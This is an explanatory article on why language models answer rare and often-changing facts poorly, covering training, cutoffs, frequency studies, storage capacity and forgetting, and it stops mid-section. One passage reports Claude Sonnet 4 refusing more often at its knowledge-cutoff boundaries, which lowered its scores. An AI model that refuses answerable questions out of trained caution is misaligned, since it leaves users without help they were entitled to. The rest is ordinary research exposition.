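# Why rare and frequently changing facts stay unreliable as language models scale

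## What are rare facts and changing facts, and how does a language model hold them?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People now ask these models many factual questions through chatbots and search assistants. The accuracy of the answers depends heavily on how often a fact appears in the model's training text and how often its correct value changes. Models answer well about common, stable facts, but much worse about *long-tail facts*, which appear in very few training documents, and *volatile facts*, whose correct value changes often, such as prices, office-holders and phone numbers.

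Errors about long-tail facts and errors about volatile facts look alike to a reader, but they have different causes. A model learns a long-tail fact weakly, or has trouble producing it when asked. It may have learned a volatile fact well, but the fact has since changed.

### How training leaves facts in the weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it turns input text into a prediction. During training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually follows would get a higher probability next time. Training therefore searches for weights that maximise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t.

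The formula contains no term for truth, so facts get into the weights only because some tokens are hard to predict without them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies with sentences such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". A model can tell from grammar that the sentence probably ends with a place name, but it must link this name to this city to predict "Shanghai". The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common, and only later learned who came from where. Zucchet and colleagues describe this process as lossy compression, because the model keeps only some of the information in the text. They also distinguish knowledge from memorisation. A model has memorised "Paris is the capital of France" if it can reproduce that exact sentence, and it knows the fact if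 it can use it in any wording.

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. This definition is in line with *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), which equates a model's knowledge with its ability to produce factual outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports evidence that many facts are stored in the middle feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and describes recall in three steps. In the unfinished sentence "The poet Dante was born in", feed-forward layers first add associations learned in training to the representation of "Dante". Attention layers, which move information between positions, then carry the relation (birthplace) to the end of the sentence. Later attention layers pick out the matching attribute,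 Florence. Other work in the same review finds that several such mechanisms run in parallel and that the answer comes from their sum. A fact held this way has no dated entry like one in a database.

### The training cutoff, and answering with or without search

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data includes little or no text, and its weights usually stay fixed after release. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* gives that model a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 9 June 2027. The model's knowledge was therefore more than four months old on its first day of service and will be more than sixteen months old on its last. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs for the company's models ranging from August 2023 to January 2026, and warns that a model may lack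 any later information.

A model's knowledge doesn't end as sharply as a single cutoff month suggests. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, close to xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024, although the model gave November 2023 when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, and its average score fell from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93, then to 0.05. Refusals rose at the same two points, so the lower scores reflect both missing knowledge and trained caution.

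Training cutoffs are blurred partly because web crawls contain old copies of pages. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff for a given source, such as Wikipedia, can differ drastically from the reported date. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may also contain a little information from after its stated cutoff, because that date may cover only the main phase of training and not the user feedback that the developer gathered afterwards. Only the release date is a strict upper bound on how recent the information in the weights can be.

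A model answers *closed-book* when it has only the question and its weights. *Retrieval* means fetching documents or live data when a question is asked and giving them to the model with the question. The weights do not change, but the model can take the answer from the fetched material instead of recalling it. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 and web search as a supported tool. Whether that model's answer reflects anything newer than April can therefore depend on whether it searched the web.

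### Two scales: how common and how changeable

How often a fact appears in text and how often its value changes are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | Value seldom or never changes | Value changes often |
|---|---|---|
| **Appears in many documents** | The capital of France | The head of government of a large country |
| **Appears in very few documents** | The birthplace of a minor historical figure | The phone number of a village pharmacy |

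*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) divides questions into twelve classes by how often their answers change, from "within an hour" to "never". The chemical symbol for gold never changes, while the president of the United States changes every few years. The rate can also vary depending on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change several times a day during the Games and then not at all until the next ones. The rate varies in this way for 1,121 of the 4,031 questions in the paper's dataset.

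*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how long different kinds of content last in Wikipedia's revision history. Categories and identifiers had a median lifetime of 21 years, which is most of Wikipedia's existence, while groups made up largely of lead sentences and other evolving content lasted 48 to 63 days. These figures measure how long content stays on the page, and an editor can rewrite a lead sentence even when nothing in the world has changed.

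The pharmacy's phone number is the hardest of the four examples, partly because nobody can work it out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) defines an incompressible fact as one that does not follow from other facts or from regularities in language, so a model must store it outright. Storing an institution's founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits of information. Six arbitrary digits of a phone number take about twenty, and one wrong digit makes the number useless. Many other rare facts allow a decent guess. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) points out, for example, that models can use clues in a person's name to answer questions about nationality.

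An *exposure* is one occurrence of a given fact in a model's training, in whatever wording. Whenever the fact's value changes, the count of exposures for the new value starts from zero. When a head of government leaves office, thousands of documents name the successor within days, and the next model will be trained on them. But a pharmacy's new phone number may appear only on its own website, while three old directories still list the previous one. Even a newly trained model could then have had more exposures to the wrong number than to the right one. Search also helps less in this case, because there are so few pages to find.

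### How unevenly text covers the world

Long-tail facts matter because they are the great majority of facts. Mentions in large bodies of text roughly follow a power law, often Zipf's law, under which the number of mentions of the item at rank r is proportional to 1/r. Suppose a collection of text covers 10,000 facts and mentions the most common one 10,000 times. The tenth most common then gets 1,000 mentions, the hundredth gets 100, the thousandth gets 10, and the last gets one. The top 100 facts get about 53% of all mentions. The 9,000 facts below rank 1,000 get fewer than ten mentions each, but together they make up 90% of the facts and nearly a quarter of the mentions.

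Real distributions can be even steeper. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, sorted the titles in the film database IMDb by user votes. The top 767 titles, about 0.01% of the total, had received a third of all votes, and another 4,113 had received the next third. The remaining 7.5 million shared the rest. The skew was milder in DBpedia, a structured database drawn from Wikipedia, where they ranked entities by how much information was recorded about them. The top 1.3% of entities accounted for the first third of that information, and the bottom 83% for the last third.

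Rarity has no agreed definition. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes low-resource languages and specialist practice as well as rare entities, and notes that a fact that is rare on the web may be elementary within its own field. The most direct measure is how many training documents mention the fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that contain both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They checked 300 question-and-answer pairs by hand, reading one matching document for each. Only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and a further 27% contained something relevant, so the count is noisy. Counting documents by only one of the two names is worse, because those counts did not correlate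 with accuracy for questions where fewer than five documents contained both names.

Such counting is expensive (the annotation alone took about three weeks on a 128-core machine), and many developers do not publish their training text. Researchers therefore use stand-ins:

- Monthly page views on Wikipedia, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* used for its 14,000 questions because they are cheap to obtain.
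- The number of statements about an entity in a database such as Wikidata or DBpedia.
- Citation counts, for scholars. Li sampled computer scientists in this way, but also observed that two researchers with similar counts can get very different treatment from a model, which tends to recognise the one whose work had broad impact and miss the one whose citations are spread over many incremental papers.

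All three stand-ins generally rank people, places and things, whereas the joint document count ranks facts. A much-viewed page can contain a detail that appears nowhere else. The stand-ins are good enough to show that accuracy falls with rarity, but figures based on page views and document counts are not interchangeable.

### Four routes to a wrong answer

A model can arrive at a wrong answer in four ways:

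1. It never stored the fact.
2. It stored the fact but does not recall it when asked.
3. It stored a value that was correct and later became false.
4. It looked the fact up, and the page was itself old or wrong.

*Encoding* means having a fact stored in the weights, and *recall* means producing it in response to an ordinary question. When a model answers incorrectly, an accuracy score alone doesn't show which one failed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test encoding, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, using two wordings in each direction. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played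 its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it could answer all four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall between a quarter and a third when answering immediately, and 11–12% even when they could first write out their reasoning. Google's small Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, had failed to encode 85%. The recall test is strict because it requires four correct answers. Facts from Wikipedia are also fairly prominent for long-tail facts, and a phone number from two local directories is much more likely to be missing from the weights.

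The third route produces a *stale answer*, one that was once correct and no longer is. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) write in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that "many facts come with an expiration date", and most models learn from a snapshot taken at one moment. The consequences can be serious. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for intervention. The model's answer relied on older, less protective American thresholds, with no warning that they might be out of date. Their measurements indicate that the model's knowledge probably ended in October 2023, and the European Union made exactly that level its biological limit in February 2024.

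Retrieval can make up for a model's outdated memory, but its usefulness depends on what it finds. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reported that supplying a passage from Wikipedia could make large models less accurate about popular subjects, because the passage was sometimes misleading. A search can also return incomplete results, or the model may not search at all because nothing in the question indicates that the answer may have changed.

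If a chatbot gives the wrong phone number for the village pharmacy, any of the four routes could be the cause, and the reply would read the same in each case. More exposures in training or a larger network can help if the model never stored the number, and extra reasoning can help if the model stored it but fails to recall it. None of these fixes helps if the pharmacy changed its number last spring. The model then needs newer training text or a lookup, and the lookup works only if somebody has updated the page.

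## How much does accuracy depend on how often a fact appears in training text?

Accuracy rises steeply with frequency. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when ten training documents were relevant to the question, and more than 55% when ten thousand were. Later studies with cleaner counts and newer models mostly find the same upward trend. The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure frequency, and on whether they ask for one particular fact or let the model generate text freely.

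### Counting relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking, which identifies the person, place or thing a piece of text refers to. A linking program should give "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" the same identifier, and a footballer called Dante a different one. The researchers ran such a program over 2.1 terabytes of training text and listed the documents that mention each entity. They then ran it over two standard collections of questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer. If a question named several entities, they used the one that shared the most documents with the answer. They discarded questions with a count of zero, because the most likely cause was a linking error, so the results don't cover facts that are missing from the training text.

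The models had between 125 million and 176 billion parameters, and each answered closed-book after seeing four example questions with answers. Accuracy rose with the document count for every model. For BLOOM, each tenfold increase in documents added roughly ten percentage points. At that rate, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

Only about 60% of the counted documents were relevant, and such noise usually flattens a trend, so the true dependence may be steeper than the measured one. A fact that is rare in one large collection of text is usually rare in others. Across five collections, including Wikipedia and several web crawls, the counts for the same questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 (1 would mean an identical ordering). Counts from public text can therefore help estimate how rare a fact is in training text that a developer keeps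 secret.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) counted more carefully in *NanoKnow*, which tests nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million publicly available educational web pages. For each question, they retrieved up to 100 promising pages, kept those containing the exact answer, and used another language model to confirm from the surrounding text that the page answered the question. In the models with about two billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high for questions with at least 51 confirmed pages as for those with one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered almost no questions correctly, however many confirmed pages there were.

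Gu and colleagues also looked at questions for which they found no confirmed page. In Natural Questions, one 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 0.8% of these correctly, compared with about 20% of the questions with at least one confirmed page. Small models like this one can seldom work out or guess an answer that isn't in their training text.

The pattern also appears early in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined six saved stages of OLMo, an open model. Across languages, the chance of a correct answer rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, and this relationship grew stronger as training continued.

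### Is frequency really the cause?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare things are simply harder, using a part of Natural Questions in which five people had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They marked one person's answer against those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, probably because questions about rare subjects tend to be simple and the subjects' Wikipedia pages are short. Since these people had the text to read, the comparison shows that the rare questions are clear and answerable, but not that a person would know the answers from memory.

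A retraining experiment gives more direct evidence. Kandpal and colleagues grouped TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents, with each group covering a tenfold range, and picked 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to these questions from C4, a large collection of web text, which removed about 30% of it. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest and compared it with the same kind of model trained on all of C4.

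Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the original model seldom answered those correctly. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop. The experiment is good evidence that relevant documents cause a model to know common facts. The evidence is weaker for rare facts, because accuracy on them was already too low to fall much.

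Frequency doesn't fully determine which facts a model learns. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia after labelling every mention of an entity, including indirect ones such as "the team", so they could track which facts appeared in each stretch of training. Their one-billion-parameter model learned roughly 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times in a stretch, and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. Wording may also matter, since among very common facts, the ones the model got right came more often from passages that named both of the fact's entities explicitly.

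### Page views as a substitute for counting

PopQA, the test in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that measures popularity by page views, covers 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 called davinci-003 answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly, while GPT-3 scored 35% on the whole test. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and correctness was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and about 0.1 for a much smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. Because each answer is either right or wrong, even a strong dependence on page views gives a correlation well below 1.

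Popularity strongly affected accuracy on questions about who directed a film, but the models did well at every level of popularity on questions about which country something is in. This is probably because a model can often guess a village's country from its name but cannot guess a film's director from its title.

Page views are a good guide to large differences in how often things appear in training text, such as between a famous river and an obscure one, but a poor guide to small differences, such as between two obscure rivers. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo. Page views had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with these counts. Among the rarest entities the correlation was only 0.10, and for rare people and places it was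 practically zero. Part of this contrast comes from the sampling. They took the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type and left out the middle, which raises the overall correlation, while the narrow range of counts among the rare entities lowers the correlation within that group.

Other stand-ins for how often a fact appears in training text also agree poorly with each other. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), an entity's page views had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with how often it appeared in a sample of Wikipedia text. A third measure, the number of facts in a database that point to the entity, correlated slightly less with both. ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 such facts but appeared only once in the sampled text.

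On PopQA, Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both a question's subject and its answer tracked accuracy more closely than page views or the count for either entity alone. Their models answered about 7% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. The overall score is much lower because PopQA consists mostly of rare facts.

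### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service called SourceVerify then checked 8,913 references against public catalogues. Correct details, such as the title, authors and year, raised a reference's score, and contradicted details lowered it. Multiplying this by a score for relevance to the topic gave a quality between 0 and 1. The formula is:

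quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

- P is the number of parameters in the model. The fitted numbers below only make sense if P is in billions.
- S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. It stands in for how often the topic appears in training text.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- α = 1.48 and β = 0.46 set how strongly quality depends on model size and on topic frequency.
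- γ = −5.19 sets how large P and S must be before quality starts to climb.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with a million works, the sum in brackets is 2.73 + 2.76 − 5.19 = 0.30, which gives a quality of 0.57. If the topic has only a thousand works, the sum falls to −1.08 and the quality to 0.25.

Smith and colleagues explain the formula as a ratio of signal to noise. A network stores far more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up interference from others. The signal for a fact grows with how often the fact appeared in training. The interference shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts, which is higher in larger models. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the interference.

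If signal strength is a power of frequency, and N is a power of model size, then the ratio of signal to noise is a product of the two. The logarithm of a product is a sum, which is why the formula adds two terms. The sigmoid conveniently keeps the result between 0 and 1, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their theory motivates this choice but does not prove it. Their data fit the explanation but do not rule out others.

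The formula accounts for about 60% of the variance in quality across 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Within single model families, the formula accounts for 74–94% of the variance, although each family contributed only three to six models. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from differences in training, since two models of equal size could differ in quality by as much as 0.23. In the wider group of 38 models, 37 did better on more common topics.

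At the bottom of the curve, models produce text that looks like a reference but draws on almost no memory of real publications. Llama 3.2 1B, which has one billion parameters, gave 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

In this formula, β measures the effect of topic frequency, so it is a poor guide to what happens when one particular fact appears ten times as often. Another thousand papers on climate change would mostly add new facts rather than repeat old ones. The models also chose which references to give, so on a broad topic they could pick the most famous works.

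Citation counts are a closer measure of how often an individual fact appears, because many other papers print a much-cited paper's title and authors. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model could recall less-cited papers, as the signal-to-noise account predicts.

These results depend on SourceVerify, a company that one of the study's authors co-founded. The other four authors ran the validation. In 301 human ratings, the service never passed a fabricated reference as real. It missed some real papers, but the model had gotten at least one detail wrong in each of those references.

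### Rare subjects in newer models

The gap persists in more recent systems. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, asked three models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They split each category into three groups by page views, with each group accounting for a third of the total views. The top group of rivers had only 81 members out of nearly 41,000. An automated checker broke each response into separate claims, usually 25 to 30 of them, and looked for support on the subject's Wikipedia page. These are the shares of GPT-5's claims in English that it found support for:

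| | Most viewed | Middle | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Car models | 77% | 72% | 63% |

Accuracy dropped more for a small Llama model with eight billion parameters, from 58% to 25% for rivers. Braslavski and colleagues excluded subjects with very short Wikipedia pages, so accuracy may be even lower for the most obscure rivers.

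The size of the gap depends on how claims are checked. A little-viewed river's Wikipedia page may omit a true detail, in which case the checker marks the claim as unsupported. When the checker could also use other Wikipedia pages found by search, GPT-5's gap between the most and least viewed rivers shrank from 24 points to 13, mainly because the score for the most viewed rivers fell. The extra pages perhaps caused checking errors. The most viewed subjects still scored higher in all three categories.

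River lengths are simpler to test because a program can compare the numbers directly. GPT-5's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 51 km for the most viewed rivers and 99 km for the least viewed, even though the least viewed rivers are generally shorter. Some of the reference values were wrong. For example, Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia gave 156 miles.

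Frequency also affects which version of a disputed fact a model gives. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and tested 32 models. The strongest models failed outright on only 2–3% of these questions, but even the best one gave both versions only 52% of the time. Models tended to give just the more common version when many more documents supported it, and were more likely to give both when the less common version appeared in more documents.

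The low failure rate does not show that these models have mastered long-tail facts, because Pan and colleagues kept a question only if they could find an authoritative public source for each answer, such as Wikipedia, in addition to the pages they started from. This excluded facts that exist only on one obscure website. Results also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, both versions appeared in 39% of answers about people, organisations and events, but in only 6% of answers about consumer products and services.

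### Why a model can be less precise about famous subjects

Giordano and Razniewski (2026) report the opposite result in *Beyond Questions*. They asked models to list all the facts they could about a named subject, then compared the lists with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these reference documents support. Coverage, which the paper calls recall, is the share of the reference facts that the model's list includes. They measured a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata.

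| Wikidata statements about the subject | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 coverage | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 69% | 34% | 37% | 35% |
| 20 to 49 | 64% | 34% | 43% | 37% |
| 50 or more | 62% | 47% | 48% | 47% |

GPT-5.4 recalled more about popular subjects, but a smaller share of its statements about them had support. The seven-point drop is probably not just chance. With 500 sampled statements per group, the standard error of the difference is about three points, or somewhat more because several statements can concern the same subject. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on both measures for popular subjects, and Llama 4 Scout showed no clear trend.

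GPT-5.4's drop most likely occurs because models list more facts about famous subjects. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, and perhaps five or ten for less popular ones. Suppose a model lists ten facts about a minor bridge and gets seven right, then lists 60 about a famous bridge and gets 37 right. Its precision falls from 70% to 62%, although it gives five times as many correct facts. The longer list has to go beyond well-known facts to include details that rarely appear in text, even text about a famous bridge.

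This would also explain why GPT-5 had the opposite pattern in the study by Braslavski and colleagues. It made about 30 claims per river for the most viewed rivers and 27 for the least viewed. With answers of similar length, it ran out of reliable knowledge much sooner on the obscure rivers.

The prompt also told models to return an empty list if they did not know the subject. Subjects that a model leaves blank cannot lower its precision, so a model that returns an empty list when unsure will have higher precision on rare subjects than one that guesses. GPT-5.4 seems to guess less than DeepSeek V3.2. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 things that do not exist, GPT-5.4 made up 213 statements about 22 of them, whereas DeepSeek made up 1,944 about 43. DeepSeek's guesses would lower its precision most on rare subjects.

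Some of GPT-5.4's unsupported statements may also be true. In the main experiment, which covered 20 models, the reference text contradicted only 7% of the sampled statements, and the checker could neither confirm nor refute another 44%. Twenty documents cover a smaller share of what people have written about a celebrity than about a minor official, so true statements are probably marked unsupported more often for popular subjects.

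Popularity can also make one kind of mistake more common, in which the model gives an answer that training has linked to the subject but that is wrong for the question. For example, it might give the city where a politician made a career as the politician's birthplace. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), such errors rose from 1% of a Llama model's answers about the least viewed subjects to 14% for the most viewed. Correct answers rose from 5% to 52%, so popularity still helped overall when the question asked for one fact.

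A subject's popularity is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a model knows about it, but a weak one to whether a particular statement is right, because that depends more on how often the statement itself appeared in training.

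## Why is a fact seen only a few times in training learned badly?

Models recall a fact more accurately when more training documents contain it, but that trend doesn't explain why they learn rare facts so badly. The weights might lack room for them. The model might forget a fact before it appears in training again, or updates from other text might overwrite it. Many rare facts also never appear in the training text at all. Researchers have studied these obstacles mostly with invented material, which lets them control exactly how often each item appears in training.

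### Room in the weights

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual information a network can hold. They trained models with one million to 500 million parameters only on biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, so a model could get them right only by storing them. With 200 possible cities, a birth city carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A whole biography carries about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

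A model can also store part of a fact. If it gives the right city a probability of 1/200, it has stored nothing about that fact. At a probability of 1/2 it has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits, and at 1 it has stored all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these amounts and divided the total by the number of parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models that stored the most held about 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the most they held was about 1 bit per parameter. The network's depth and width made little difference.

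Lack of space is not the main obstacle to storing a rare fact such as a phone number. A random ten-digit number carries about 33 bits (log₂ 10¹⁰), which 17 parameters could hold at 2 bits each, or 33 parameters at 1 bit each. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters would have room for the digits of about 420 million such numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model of this size could store more than the combined knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

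The example leaves out several other uses of the model's capacity. The model must also store whose number it is. In the biographies, picking out one million names from 160 million possible ones adds about seven bits per person, and real businesses have longer and more varied names. A real model also needs its weights for grammar, reasoning and computer code. Real phone numbers are not fully random, though, so a model that knows the area code needs fewer bits for the rest.

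Allen-Zhu and Li also tested recall by training their models further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asking about the other half. The models could answer questions about nearly everything they had stored, though those filled to capacity were somewhat less accurate. But the wording of these biographies changed constantly during training. In an earlier study by the same researchers, models trained on a single wording of each person's biography could recite it but answered almost no questions about it correctly. Rare facts are at a disadvantage here too, because they appear in few documents and so in few wordings, and online directories often copy each other.

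Two bits per parameter may not be a fixed limit. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer networks on up to 49,920 random facts, each shown up to 40,000 times. They searched for the narrowest network that could recall every fact, where width is how many numbers represent each token. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, far more slowly than earlier experiments suggested.

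However, total storage needs may grow faster than this result suggests. Besides its layer, each network had a table with one row of numbers for every name, so the table grew with the set of facts, and it may hold much of the information. Basareh and colleagues attribute the low capacity in earlier experiments partly to too little training, which again suggests that exposure limits learning more than storage space does.

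### Useful facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li's first experiments were kind to rare facts, because the models saw nothing else. They then made the training text more like the web. Only one eighth of it came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that the average one appeared less than once in the whole run. The model could learn almost nothing from this junk, yet it sharply reduced what the model learned from the useful text:

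| Other seven eighths of the text | Exposures per useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies that hardly ever repeat | 100 | About 1/20 |
| The same | 300 | About 1/3 |
| The same | 600 | About 2/3 |
| The same | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | No loss |
| Biographies that hardly ever repeat, with a marker on each useful text | 100 | About 1/2 |
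| The same, with the marker | 300 | No loss |

At one twentieth of a bit per parameter, the ten-digit phone number would need about 660 parameters instead of 17, which is still a tiny part of a modern model. More important, learning depends steeply on exposure when the text is diluted. Going from 100 to 300 exposures raised the stored amount almost sevenfold.

The marker was a single special token at the start of every useful text. From training alone, the model learned to prioritize memorizing the text that followed it. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a web address, such as wikipedia.org, placed in front of each page. A model may therefore be more likely to learn a rare fact from a site full of reliable, repeated information than the same fact from an unknown site.

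Network design can also matter more for rarer facts. Llama and Mistral models use a "gated" type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train. In the experiments without junk, using this layer did not reduce capacity when each fact was seen 1,000 times, but reduced it by a factor of about 1.3 when each fact was seen 100 times. A test that covers only well-known facts would not reveal such a difference.

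All these experiments used at least 100 exposures for the useful facts. A village pharmacy's phone number may have three.

### Forgetting between exposures

A fact that appears only a few times in training also has long gaps between appearances. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to a fact during those gaps in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training partly trained versions of OLMo, adding 120 invented passages to the normal text, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. The model saw some passages once and others ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, either in identical wording or paraphrased. At each step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences, such as "Mars […] experienced substantial political transformation during Zorgon's leadership".

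The probability the model assigned to a fact rose soon after each exposure, then began to fall almost at once as training moved on to other text. If the next exposure came soon enough, the new gain added to what remained of the old one, so the model learned the fact through many small gains.

The fading follows a simple curve. For paraphrased passages and reworded test sentences, the results for the seven-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of training come to roughly:

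share of the gain that remains = 1 − 0.23 log₁₀ t

Here t is the number of training steps since the peak that followed the last exposure, and the gain is measured in log probability. About 54% of the gain remains after 100 steps, 31% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. It reaches zero after about 21,000 steps, or 87 billion tokens.

Chang and colleagues call the longest gap between exposures that still lets gains build up the *learnability threshold*. If the gaps are longer, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, and training longer with the same spacing doesn't help. With a threshold of 87 billion tokens, a fact would need about 17 evenly spaced exposures in a run of 1.5 trillion tokens for gains to build up.

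That number is only a rough guide. The researchers followed the fading for about 1,500 steps, then extrapolated to a period about fourteen times as long to estimate when it would reach zero. They expect the threshold to differ between facts, partly because related facts in the training text can help. A single sharp threshold would also fit poorly with the gradual rise in accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues found, and with the one-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt*, which learned some facts from ten exposures or fewer. Chang and colleagues also measured probabilities rather than answers, so their results don't show how much a fact's probability must rise before a model states it correctly.

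Repeating a fact in identical wording produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing it, but the model lost those gains faster, and both approaches ended at a similar level. Ten identical copies of a directory entry therefore help less in the long run than their immediate effect suggests.

The model also didn't get better at picking up facts as training progressed. Versions that had seen 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about the same amount from each exposure to a fact. More training text seems to help mainly because it shows the model more facts, more often.

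### Interference from other text

What a model gains from seeing a fact fades because the model keeps learning from other text, and every update changes weights that many facts share. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies this competition for weights, first in a small mathematical model and then in language models. In the mathematical model, a network learns several tasks at once, and each task consists of features of different importance. A feature's utility is its task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance. A network with room for n features ends up with the n with the highest utility.

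Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the training examples and a rare one makes up 5%. In both, the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task, including details that hardly matter. It learns a feature for the rare task only if it has room for a fifth.

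When a small network does see a rare example, it briefly learns something from it. The common task then pulls the same weights back, and the network starts almost from scratch at the next rare example. A larger network escapes this cycle because it can learn the common task almost completely. Training changes weights only in response to errors, so a task that the network has mastered barely moves them. Huang and colleagues derive an upper limit for the total push from the common tasks:

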